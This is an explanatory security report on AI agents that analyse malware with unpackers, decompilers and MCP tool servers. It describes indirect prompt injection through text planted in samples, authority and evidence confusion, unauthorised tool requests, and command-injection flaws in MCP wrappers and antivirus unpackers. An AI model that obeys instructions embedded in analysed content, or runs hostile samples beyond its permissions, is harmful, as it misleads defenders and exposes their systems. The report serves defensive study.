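# Tool-calling AI agents in malware analysis: how unpackers, deobfuscators and other tools can be turned against the defender

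## What is an AI malware-analysis pipeline, and which tools does it call?

Malware analysis determines what a suspicious file does, such as whether it steals passwords, encrypts a disk, lets an intruder in, or is harmless. Security teams need to know this before they can decide whether to block the file and what to look for on other machines. The thorough method is reverse engineering, in which a specialist reconstructs a program's logic from the finished file. This is slow, and files arrive faster than specialists can analyze them. Microsoft's Defender antivirus platform covers more than a billion active devices a month, according to the company's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, and human experts still have to review files that its automated systems cannot classify.

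Over the past two years, security teams have begun to give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until a task is done. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named program with given arguments, and the software that carries out the request is called the harness. An AI malware-analysis pipeline consists of the agent, the harness, the suspicious file (the sample), the tools used to examine it, and the final report. Unlike in most other uses of agents, the material under study comes from someone who wants the analysis to fail and may well expect a language model to read it.

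### Packing, obfuscation and the tools that undo them

Malware authors can make their code harder to recognise by packing it. *Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* (2009) describes a packer as a tool that compresses or encrypts the original program and attaches a short routine called a loader stub. When someone starts the packed file, the stub runs first, restores the original code and jumps to its normal starting point. Anyone inspecting the file on disk sees the stub and a block of what looks like noise. Makers of legitimate software also pack their products to hinder cracking and illegal copying, so packing alone doesn't prove that a file is malicious.

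Obfuscation leaves the code in place but makes it hard to read by adding meaningless names, encoded text and unnecessary steps. In one published demonstration, an agent analyzed a batch script that stored single characters in dozens of variables and joined them to build its commands.

Estimates of how much malware is packed vary by platform and by study. The 2009 paper cited an estimate of 79%. On macOS, *MALET & Katalina* (2026) found packers in only 1.36% of its malware samples, but noted that layered commercial protectors are common on Windows. The most common packer is probably UPX, a free program that accounted for 75% of the packed samples in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021). Low counts may be too low, because a good packer also hides the fact that a program is packed. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*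 (2025) tested a new detector on an older collection of 26,326 supposedly unpacked programs and found packed data in about 24% of those labelled as native. Manual inspection suggested that the earlier tool had missed many of them.

Three kinds of tool work against all this:

- An unpacker recovers a program from the compressed or encrypted form in which its author hid it.
- A deobfuscator rewrites deliberately confusing code into a readable equivalent.
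- A decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code. Ghidra, which is free, and the commercial IDA Pro are the best known.

A decompiler's output is a reconstruction of the original source code. It lacks the original comments, which compilers discard, and usually the programmer's function names. But text that the program uses while running, such as a web address or an error message, survives word for word.

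### Reading a file and running it

Static analysis means examining a file without running it. Dynamic analysis means running it and recording what it does, normally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Static analysis is safer, but packing is designed to defeat it. Dynamic analysis shows real behaviour, but only what occurs during the run, and a lot of malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing malicious if it finds them. *LLM4CodeRE* (2026) describes traditional static and dynamic methods as brittle against packing, obfuscation and other techniques meant to hinder analysts.

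Google's agent for malware analysis makes the user choose between uploading a file "as context", which sends it to the model as text, and having the file analysed, which runs it in a sandbox (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026, *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*).

The distinction between reading a sample and running it is less clear for unpackers. An unpacker can reverse ordinary UPX packing by reading the file, because the format is known. A home-made packer may not use a known format, so the practical approach is often to run the sample under supervision, let its loader stub restore the original program, and copy that program out of memory. REMnux's *Use Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the AI tools in a Linux toolkit for malware analysts, includes commands that let an agent control a live debugger, including one for unpacking. These commands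 are disabled by default and need a separate Windows virtual machine.

An emulator imitates enough of a processor and an operating system to follow a program's steps without running it on a real machine. *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*, a walkthrough of a real session on REMnux, shows why an agent might need one. Pattern-matching tools had labelled the sample as both UPX-packed and written in AutoIt, a Windows scripting language. It was neither, so the unpackers for both failed. The agent then emulated the program and traced 62 requests to the operating system, which showed the program decompressing a hidden component and writing it to disk, but the emulation stopped before the second stage.

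Deobfuscation can also require running code. In 2024, Google Cloud gave its Gemini model a code interpreter so that it could write and run small programs to decode hidden strings. The model writes these programs, but their logic and input come from the sample.

### The agent loop

An automated pipeline can include a language model without being an agent. *MalCVE* (2025) describes a fixed sequence for malicious Java files: a decompiler runs first, then a deobfuscator, then a model that summarises the code. If decompilation fails, the pipeline drops the file. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, so a misleading sample can influence which tools run as well as what the model reports.

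*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, and malware-analysis agents follow the same pattern. The harness first assembles the model's input, called the prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and their arguments, and the user's request. Each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model operates on, and the model generates new tokens in response.

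Those tokens form either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to decompile one function. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the decompiler, appends the output to the prompt as text, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the earlier request and its result, and the model generates the next call from it, perhaps to decompile a second function that the first one uses. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call.

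Whatever a tool prints early in a session normally stays in the prompt for every later decision, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). Codex therefore replaces a long history with a shorter one. REMnux's tool server condenses results larger than about 32 kilobytes and saves the full output to files. Late in a long investigation, an agent may be working from a summary of earlier output.

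### MCP and GhidraMCP

Agents now usually connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which small servers provide the tools. Each server lists its tools with descriptions and runs them on request. A harness that supports MCP can use any of these servers, so developers don't have to write a new connector for every pairing of agent and tool.

GhidraMCP, which the developer LaurieWired published on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2025, does this for Ghidra. LaurieWired writes in *ghidraMCP* that it lets a model decompile a program, list its functions, classes, imports and exports, and rename functions and data. Because it can rename things, the agent can alter the analyst's working file as well as read it. Others have built on the idea, and a separate project also called *GhidraMCP* offers 70 tools.

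To decompile a program's main function, for example, the model produces a tool call. The harness passes the call to the MCP server, which forwards it to a plug-in running inside Ghidra. Ghidra decompiles the function, and the resulting C-like code returns by the same route to the model's prompt. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) used this arrangement for their experiments in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, with the coding assistant Cline as the harness and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, processing the code.

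When Ghidra decompiles a program, it produces the layout and reconstructs the logic, but any text stored in the program appears exactly as the malware's author wrote it. Even a decompiler that makes no errors can therefore output text written by the attacker. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes the origin of a record, which may be a trustworthy tool, from the origin of its contents, which may be the attacker.

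### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow instructions it should not follow. In direct prompt injection, the person typing the request supplies the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material an agent will read during its normal work, so the attacker does not need access to the agent. REMnux warns its users that malware samples can contain such text.

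The weakness comes from how language models produce text. Crawford and colleagues write the basic step as

P(r_{m+1} | q_1 … q_n, r_1 … r_m)

which is the probability of the next response token, given the n tokens of the query and the m response tokens generated so far. On the right of the bar there is one sequence. The system instructions are in it, and so are the analyst's request and the strings that a tool pulled out of the malware. A database can receive a command and the data for that command through separate channels, and a well-written program never confuses them. A language model has no second channel.

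Role labels are meant to compensate for this. But a label is only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's training to follow it can fail. When Santos-Grueiro presented content from samples strictly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the number of unsafe tool requests fell by more than half, but not to zero.

### Three systems in use

Microsoft announced Project Ire in August 2025 as a prototype that classifies software without assistance. It starts with automated triage of the file's type and structure. Two analysis frameworks, Ghidra and angr, then reconstruct the program's control flow, meaning the possible orders in which its code can run. The model works through the functions one at a time, using several decompilers, a documentation search and sandboxes that examine memory. Each result goes into a log that Microsoft calls the chain of evidence, and a validator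 tool checks the claims in the final report against that log. In one published case, the model labelled a function as a defence against debuggers, and the validator flagged the claim as unsupported.

Microsoft reported two tests of Ire. On a public set of Windows drivers, 98% of the files Ire called malicious were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it caught 83% of the malicious files (a recall of 0.83). In the second test, which is closer to real work, Ire ran unattended on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify. Its precision was 0.89, but its recall was 0.26, so it missed about three-quarters of the malware. These results are from mid-2025 models, and newer models may do much better. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the current project page, still cites the driver results and says that Ire will ship within the Defender organisation as Binary Analyzer.

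REMnux is meant to leave more to the human analyst. *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, by the toolkit's creator, Lenny Zeltser, describes an MCP server that gives an agent access to more than 200 tools. One call, analyze_file, identifies a file's type and runs the tools that suit it, about 16 for a typical Windows program. Another, run_tool, executes any command the agent composes. Zeltser wants the analyst to direct the investigation and treat the agent's conclusions as hypotheses.

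The agent can complete many steps between instructions. *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer* records a session of about eight minutes and more than 30 tool calls, which the agent handled "largely on its own". It opened a self-extracting archive and deciphered the batch script mentioned earlier, which spelled its commands letter by letter. The script was written to join four file fragments into a program and run it. The agent wrote Python code to join them without running the result, then ran its analysis tools on the program, which turned out to be an information stealer. The toolkit's own maker gave this demonstration on a chosen sample, so it shows what an agent can do but not how often it fails.

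Google's agent is part of the company's commercial threat-intelligence service. It unpacks archives, trying common passwords if needed, and extracts and decompiles the scripts inside compiled AutoIt programs. Google's *Advanced HTA & Office Document Analysis* (2026) reports that since May 2026 the agent has also had an isolated file system that lasts for the whole session, so it can extract an intermediate piece of code, store it and come back to it. It classifies Office documents as benign, suspicious or malicious. In the cases that Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra describe, people then decide what to block and which machines to isolate. Google's two documents give no error rates.

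### A running example: the invoice script

In a hypothetical case used below, an accounts clerk receives an email with a script attached, named to look like an invoice. The company's mail filter holds the message and passes the script to an AI agent, which must determine whether it is malicious, what it does, and which traces of it the security team should search for elsewhere. The agent works in a disposable virtual machine. It has a shell (a tool that runs any command), a deobfuscator, an unpacker, and Ghidra through MCP. It can also write to the company's case records, which the analyst on duty reads.

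The agent's first tool call identifies the file as JavaScript, most of it on one very long line. Its second call runs the file through the deobfuscator, which returns readable code. The script decodes a long block of characters into a Windows program, saves the program in a temporary folder and runs it. The agent then writes a few lines of Python that only decode the block, so it can extract the program without running it.

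The result is a small Windows program. An identification tool detects that it is packed with UPX, and the unpacker reverses the packing by reading the file. The agent now has the original program, which is considerably larger than the packed version. It lists the program's strings, which include a web address, the names of the files where browsers keep saved passwords, and several lines of English addressed to an AI analyst.

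Those lines are now in the prompt, along with the clerk's email and the security team's instructions. If all goes well, the model treats them as part of the sample and asks Ghidra to decompile the function that refers to the web address. The decompiled code copies the saved passwords and sends them to that address. The agent reports that the sample is a malicious password stealer and lists the address and file names to search for. It also quotes the lines meant for an AI analyst as another suspicious feature. The analyst checks the decompiled function against the report, still without running the script or the program inside it, then blocks the address and has the same email removed from eleven other mailboxes.

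## Where are the trust boundaries, and what can an attacker control?

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The invoice script crosses one when the deobfuscator opens it. The other boundaries depend on what the attacker can do at the start, which security researchers describe in a threat model.

### What the attacker starts with

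In Santos-Grueiro's threat model for reverse engineering with language models, the attacker controls the sample and, through it, much of what Ghidra and similar tools print. The attacker does not control the analyst's instructions, the rules in the harness, the model provider, or the tool programs. For agents in general, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes what the attacker controls as "content, not code".

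An attacker controls the malware's content, including the program's instructions, its text, any function names the author chose to leave in, the labels on sections of the file, and whatever the program prints or sends when it runs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers may also know which tools an agent has and, for open-source agents, its standing instructions. Anyone can download REMnux, so a malware author can test malware against the same tools that an analyst will use.

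The model is harder to place because the attacker doesn't own it, but anything it writes after reading the sample may depend on the sample. Mellafe Zuvic therefore puts the harness and the tools inside the trust boundary and leaves the model outside, as an untrusted parser of text. This means only that a request from the model is not evidence that the analyst wanted the requested action.

This threat model excludes supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with the model or a tool before the defender installs it. Santos-Grueiro's version also excludes exploits against the analysis tools, because his experiments assume that the tools work correctly. That assumption is too strong for a whole pipeline, since an attacker who starts with no control over an unpacker may gain it by sending a file that triggers a bug. This report therefore counts exploits against tools as attacks.

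### Six boundaries

Material from the sample crosses six trust boundaries on its way to a decision. The analysis stops if any of them blocks everything, so the defender has to restrict what may cross each one.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What must not cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to tool | The bytes of the file, for the tool to parse | Control over the tool's own process |
| Tool output to model | Code, strings and logs, as material to study | Authority to give the model instructions |
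| Model to tool request | A proposed tool call with its arguments | Permission for that call to run |
| Tool to host and network | Reads and writes inside a disposable workspace | Access to passwords, other cases or addresses the sample chose |
| Findings to report | Claims, each with the evidence for it | Claims that rest only on what the sample's text asserts |
| Report to people and other systems | A verdict, traces to search for, quoted text marked as the sample's | Files that can run, live links, guesses recorded as facts |

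The agent crosses the first four boundaries repeatedly because each tool's result feeds into the next call. Passing through a trusted tool doesn't make a file any safer. In the invoice case, the unpacked Windows program is as hostile as the packed original.

Developers can easily leave the boundary between the model and its tool requests unguarded. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three software kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none has a fixed rule that checks the values the model fills in before a call runs. A format check can reject a malformed file name, but it won't catch a well-formed one that points to another customer's case. The audit covered particular versions, tested no live service and included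 no malware-analysis product. Developers can also add the missing check themselves. The gap matters more for a shell than for most tools, because an agent that can run commands with unchecked arguments can do nearly anything its account can do.

### Four routes through the invoice case

In the first route, the attacker exploits a tool. The malware's author can malform the packed program so that it triggers a bug in the unpacker and runs the author's code with the unpacker's permissions. This works even if the model never reads any of the sample, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent it. A deobfuscator that runs parts of a script to decode them can also run the author's code with its own permissions, even if it has no bug.

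In the second, the tools work properly but their output misleads the model. If the model obeys the lines addressed to an AI analyst and reports a harmless invoice, the mail filter releases the message to the clerk. This is indirect prompt injection, and it requires no improper tool call. Output can also mislead without giving instructions. The author could name the program's functions after those of a well-known accounting package and copy in its error messages, and the model might reach the wrong conclusion by ordinary inference, as human analysts also do.

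A model can also request a harmful action, such as using its shell to run the extracted program or to send a file from the case to an outside address. Text in the sample may have prompted the request, or the model may have generated it unprompted because running the invoice script seemed the quickest way to decode the block inside it. The harm depends on the machine beyond the next boundary, where the tool runs. Running the password stealer achieves little in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, but it is a break-in on a machine that holds the security team's own passwords.

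Finally, the agent can pass on malware even when its analysis is correct and no prompt injection is involved. For example, it might identify the stealer and attach the unpacked program to the case records as evidence, and a colleague might then open the attachment on an ordinary laptop. The agent can also pass on a prompt injection, even one it ignored itself, by copying the attacker's lines into a case note that a second agent later reads.

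So none of these outcomes requires prompt injection, although it makes some of them much easier to achieve. A defence that only stops prompt injection won't prevent an attacker from exploiting a tool, or the model from making a mistake on its own.

### A faithful tool can carry the attacker's words

Analysts are used to asking whether a tool is reliable. Ghidra has been open to inspection for years, and if it prints a string, that string is almost certainly in the file. It is easy to conclude that the content of the output can be trusted too, and much of the danger comes from that mistake.

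Santos-Grueiro separates five properties of any piece of tool output:

- Extraction integrity is whether the tool extracted or recorded the material correctly.
- Record origin is the tool or software that created the record.
- Payload origin is whoever controls the contents of the record.
- Instruction privilege is whether those contents may direct an action.
- Evidential weight is which claims the record can support.

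His own example is a tracer, a program that logs what another program does as it runs. Suppose the team runs the password stealer in a sandbox, and the tracer logs a message sent to the web address, containing text addressed to an AI analyst. The tracer logged the event correctly, so extraction integrity is good and the record's origin is trustworthy, but the payload's origin is the attacker. The event is good evidence that the program contacted that address. The text has no privilege to instruct anyone, and it proves only that the program sent it.

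Even an error-free decompiler reproduces the attacker's text, so a tool's reliability is not a reason to believe or obey what it prints. A careless pipeline accepts output on that basis, and better extraction doesn't fix the mistake. Running several tools doesn't help either if they all print the same string, because every copy comes from the same source.

The attacker writes both the program's code and its text, but code that the program can reach is much stronger evidence of its behaviour than any descriptive text. An attacker can put anything in a string without changing what the program does, whereas code that copies saved passwords and sends them away will do that when it runs. Attackers can also pad a program with code that never runs, so an analyst has to check that the program can reach the function in question.

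Santos-Grueiro calls it a promotion when a pipeline gives material a new role, such as turning a string into a finding. A promotion is invalid if the material lacks the authority or support that the new role requires. He tests for three kinds of invalid promotion.

In authority confusion, the model treats text from the sample as an instruction. In the invoice case, the model skips a check because a string in the program, phrased like a note from the security team, recommends skipping it. Models are prone to this because they judge who is speaking more by how text sounds than by its role label, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found.

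Evidence confusion occurs when an agent treats weak or repeated material as proof. For example, the strings tool, the decompiler and an automatic summary may all show the same phrase naming a capability that the program doesn't have, and the agent then reports the capability as confirmed by three sources. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this because the phrase doesn't contain any.

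Tainted-state promotion happens over time. For example, the agent writes in the case records that the sample might belong to a known malware family. A week later, in another session, the agent retrieves the note and reports the family as established without any new evidence. This is the least tested of the three, because no model in Santos-Grueiro's experiments tried to upgrade a stored guess without new evidence.

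Under these definitions, suspicious text in a tool's output is not a failure, and neither is quoting that text in a report. The agent in the running example was right to list the lines meant for an AI analyst as another suspicious feature of the file.

### How well does the confused deputy fit?

Security engineers use the older term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. In *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* (1988), Hardy told "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save optional debugging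 output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because it had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argues that the compiler had two authorities, the user's to write the user's files and its own to write statistics, and couldn't specify which one it was using when it asked the system to open a file. Checking for the billing file by name wouldn't have helped for long, since other sensitive files would appear in the directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a particular file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already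 having one.

An agent with a shell is much like the compiler before the repair. Its command is a string that names files, its permission comes from the account the shell runs under, and nothing connects the two. Mellafe Zuvic calls an agent that acts on the model's unchecked arguments a case of the classic confused deputy problem.

Siu and colleagues, however, use a stricter definition that excludes the invoice case. They reserve the term for attacks in which a legitimate user gets an agent to reach something that the agent has permission to reach but the user doesn't. The malware's author isn't a user, and the analyst who started the session may well have every permission the agent has. Under their definitions, an agent that obeys text in the sample is a case of indirect prompt injection, which requires that the instruction come from a source without authority and that the resulting action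 not serve the user's task.

They need the condition about the task because agents often have to follow outside text. Someone who asks an agent to cook from a recipe wants it to use the oven temperature given there. Similarly, the invoice script's decoding routine shows how to decode the hidden block, and the agent is right to follow it. But running the stealer could also be said to serve the task, because it would reveal what the program does. Siu and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their example of a recipe website that names the payment card to use. They class this as a violation, but the source test in their combined formula accepts it, because paying for the ingredients serves the order. Relevance to the task therefore can't settle whether a sample may run. A separate rule has to say where samples may run and who may start them.

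*Silent Egress* (2026) draws a different distinction: in Hardy's case it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the person in charge intended. That seems right for text that poses as part of the analyst's request, and it explains why Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's programmer knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could attach the proper capability to each. A model chooses as it goes along, based on text that the attacker partly wrote, so it may use the wrong capability even when it has a separate one for each task.

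Capabilities still limit what a confused agent can reach. An agent without a capability for the case records can't overwrite them, whatever it has read. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies Hardy's idea to agents and ties each delegated permission to a holder, a purpose and a set of allowed destinations. Malware analysis limits how much any such scheme can prevent. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates freedom from confused-deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, the principle that untrusted data must not influence trusted results. Applied without exceptions, that principle would forbid malware analysis, because the verdict has to depend on the untrusted file.

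The confused deputy is thus a good model for harmful tool requests but a poor one for other attacks. An attacker who exploits a bug in the unpacker takes it over rather than tricking it. A false verdict of "harmless" may involve no misuse of permissions, because the agent is supposed to write verdicts.

### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

Many security engineers first met the problem of data acting as instructions in SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

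Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. In December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that parameterised queries work because databases handle instructions and data differently, which language models do not. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking data as data all try to add that distinction afterwards. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that prompt injection, unlike a classical confused deputy vulnerability, may never be fixed.

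The "may" is important because the argument doesn't prove that no future model could reliably tell instructions from data. Current models already differ widely. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which injected text asked for an unauthorised action. Flagship models attempted it in 19% of trials on average and cheaper models in 60%, and one flagship never attempted it. These differences matter when choosing a model for a malware pipeline, but a model that scores zero on a fixed set of attacks may still fail when an attacker changes the wording. The NCSC's argument holds on this point, because a parameterised query protects against inputs no one has thought of yet and no published defence inside a model offers anything comparable.

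The comparison with SQL injection does suit one of the four routes, a bug in an unpacker. David C groups SQL injection with buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug, as flaws with a root cause that engineers can remove. Maintainers can likewise fix the unpacker bug, and the file that exploited it then no longer works as an attack. The same pipeline also has a problem that patches can't solve, which its owners have to live with.

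To manage this risk, David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Designers should assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If they can't accept the consequences, they should consider not using a language model for the job. The centre's advice has remained just as strict. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August it called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls on agents.

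David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works and the failures may reveal them. Malware authors can avoid this by refining the attack on their own copy of a public toolkit, where the defender can't see the failed calls.

He passes on a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Whoever wrote the invoice script has no privileges at the company. Taken literally, the rule lets the agent keep its disposable virtual machine, where the attacker gains little by controlling a shell, but removes its write access to the case records.

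The agent would still have to report its findings to someone. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for choosing which defensive tasks to automate, in which the lowest-risk tasks are often those that advise a human and don't act on systems. This is only partly reassuring for malware analysis, because if the agent advises that the invoice is genuine and the analyst on duty believes it, the script still reaches the clerk.

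## How can an unpacker or deobfuscator run hostile code by itself?

An attacker can take control of an analysis tool before the model has read any of the sample. The tool may have a bug that a malformed file triggers. It may run parts of the sample on purpose, because that is the easiest way to decode them. Or the software around the tool may turn something in the sample, such as a file name or a settings file, into a command. Antivirus programs were unpacking hostile files automatically long before AI agents did, and the flaws researchers found in them are the best guide to what can go wrong.

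### Lengths and offsets that the attacker chose

The headers of a packed file give the position (offset) and length of each block of data, and the amount of memory the restored program will occupy. The unpacker uses these numbers to reserve memory and to copy or decompress the data into it. A packer writes numbers that agree with each other, but an attacker can edit them afterwards. If the unpacker reserves memory according to one number and copies data according to a larger one, it writes past the end of the reserved memory.

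The consequences depend largely on the programming language. Java and Python check every such write and stop with an error. C and C++, which developers often choose for this kind of work because they are fast, leave the check to the programmer. If the check is missing, the surplus bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include an address that the program will later jump to. An attacker who controls that address can make the program do anything its account has permission to do.

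Symantec's antivirus engine had a flaw of this kind in its unpacker for ASPack, a commercial packer. *How to compromise enterprise endpoint* (Ormandy, 2016) reports that the engine allocated memory using a size from one field of the file, then copied in an amount of data set elsewhere in the file without checking that it would fit. On Linux and macOS, the unpacker ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. On Windows, it ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the engine scanned everything the computer read or wrote, an attacker could trigger the flaw by emailing the file, even if the recipient never opened it.

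The ASPack flaw (CVE-2016-2208) was one of eight that US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, announced together. *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (US-CERT, 2016) lists 24 affected products. Five of the flaws were in code that unpacks archives or packed programs, and the other three were in code that handles PowerPoint files and email formats. Symantec released patches, and US-CERT had no evidence of attacks when it published the alert that July.

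Ormandy thought the problem went well beyond Symantec, and he and his colleagues had already written about examples in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye. Antivirus makers write a dedicated unpacker for each common packer and use emulation for the rest. He argued that both are so complicated that they are extremely hard to make safe. Symantec made things worse by building some of its unpacking code from open-source libraries and not updating them for at least seven years, although dozens of their flaws were public.

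Even listing the text in a file may be unsafe. In 2014, the Linux version of strings, the usual command for this, first called libbfd, a library that interprets several dozen executable formats, to find the sections of the file worth searching. Zalewski (2014), in *vulnerabilities in libbfd (CVE-2014-beats-me)*, warned that users wrongly assumed strings only scanned a file for runs of printable characters. He tested libbfd with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large numbers of malformed files, and quickly got crashes that looked exploitable.

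Red Hat's record of the bug, *CVE-2014-8485 binutils* (McAllister, 2014), attributes it to missing range checks, which let a crafted file make libbfd write to an arbitrary place in memory. Any hostile code would have run with the permissions of the user who ran the command. Those permissions are less than root's, but a malware analyst's account is still valuable to an attacker. Other common utilities, including objdump and nm, used the same library.

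The developers corrected the range checks in version 2.25 of the package. They also changed strings to scan the whole file by default, without calling libbfd. The output now contains more garbage, because it includes accidental runs of characters from code and headers, but the new default also protects against undiscovered parsing bugs. Clifton (2014), replying to Zalewski, acknowledged that libbfd still had other vulnerabilities. Fixes can also be slow to arrive. Red Hat shipped the correction for version 7 of its enterprise system in November 2015, more than a year after the warning.

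### Running the code in order to read it

A deobfuscator can reverse common encoding schemes by recognising them, as a dedicated unpacker does with ASPack. But a script's author can quickly invent a new scheme. To work, the script must contain a routine that decodes the hidden text, and the easiest way to recover that text is to run the routine and collect the result. In the invoice case, this would mean giving the attacker's JavaScript to an interpreter, the program that carries out a script's instructions.

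If the deobfuscator's interpreter can open files, reach the network and start other programs, the script it runs can too, and the attacker doesn't need to find a bug. A safer deobfuscator uses an interpreter without those abilities. The attacker then has to find a flaw in the interpreter, which is a large program that handles hostile input at every step.

Microsoft's malware engine, which does the scanning for Windows Defender and several other products, had such a flaw in 2017. Its JavaScript interpreter, NScript, evaluated anything in file or network activity that looked like JavaScript. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) says NScript was highly privileged, was not sandboxed, and evaluated untrusted code by default on most modern Windows systems. Natalie Silvanovich and Ormandy, of Google's Project Zero security research team, found that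 a crafted script could take it over.

NVD's *CVE-2017-0290* (2017), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the cause as type confusion, in which a program handles data as if it were a different kind of object. For instance, it may use a number supplied by a script as a memory address. Microsoft (2017) confirmed in its advisory that merely scanning a crafted file could run an attacker's code as LocalSystem, a Windows account that controls the whole machine. As with Symantec, the attacker only had to send the victim an email.

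The researchers found the flaw on a Saturday, and the following Monday Microsoft released engine version 1.1.13704.0, which most machines would install automatically within 48 hours. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time. The 2016 and 2017 cases are therefore evidence that widely used engines had severe flaws, but not that criminals were exploiting them. Public advisories are a poor measure of exploitation, though, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw in a security product has good reason to keep it secret.

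Generic unpackers also run the sample's code, since they rely on its own loader stub to restore the original program. The unpacker has to decide when the restoration is complete, for example by watching for a jump into memory that the program has just written. Until then, the attacker's code is running, and the stub can do more than unpack. A debugger lets the analyst pause the program and inspect it, but doesn't stop it from deleting files between pauses. REMnux therefore has good reason to keep its debugger commands disabled by default.

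Emulation removes much of this danger. If an emulated program tries to delete a file, the call goes to an imitation of the operating system, and no real file is deleted. But an emulator has to imitate many system functions, and a bug in its version of any of them may let the sample reach the real machine.

That happened to the same Microsoft engine within days. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft patches another critical vulnerability in Malware Protection Engine*, Project Zero reported on 12 May 2017 that a crafted program could run code on the real machine when the engine's emulator processed it. Ormandy found that the emulator had special commands that passed an attacker's input to other parts of the engine, including a text-matching library that Microsoft had abandoned in the early 2000s. The following year, the engine needed another emergency patch for a memory error that Thomas Dullien,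 also of Project Zero, discovered, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Critical Flaw in Malware Protection Engine*. Microsoft has far more money and security staff than the volunteers who maintain most free unpackers, so those unpackers are probably no safer.

### Wrappers that turn a name into a command

An agent usually reaches its tools through a wrapper, such as an MCP server, which translates each tool call into a command for the underlying program. A carelessly written wrapper pastes the model's arguments into a line of text and passes the line to a shell. Some characters tell the shell to end one command and begin another, so a file name that contains them can make it run a second command. A wrapper can avoid this by starting the program directly and passing each argument as a separate value that no shell interprets.

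This can go wrong even if the model isn't misled. If the sample is an archive, its author chose the names of the files inside, and the model can reasonably ask a decompiler to open one of those files by name.

The mistake is common in MCP servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) describes it in a server that looks up software documentation: the server placed unchecked input directly in shell command lines, so an injected command ran with the server's own permissions. Servers for code analysis have had it too:

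- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5802* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers mcp-javadc, a server for decompiling Java. The vulnerable argument is the path of the file to decompile. The maintainer had not responded to the report when INCIBE published the entry in April 2026.
- GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Semgrep package* (2026) covers a server for Semgrep, a tool that scans source code for security problems. Version 1.0.1 fixes the flaw.
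- VulnCheck's *radare2-mcp <=1.6.0 OS Command Injection via Shell Metacharacter Bypass* covers the server for radare2, a free reverse-engineering toolkit. This server did have a filter for dangerous commands, but an attacker could get round it with the shell's special characters. Version 1.7.0 fixes it.

These advisories concern attackers who can send requests to the server directly, which a malware author normally can't do. A malware author might still exploit the same flaws if an agent copies a name from the sample into the unchecked argument, but this is an inference that none of the advisories demonstrates. There appear to be no public advisories for GhidraMCP or for the MCP servers that connect agents to IDA Pro. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because flaws in small projects often go unreported.

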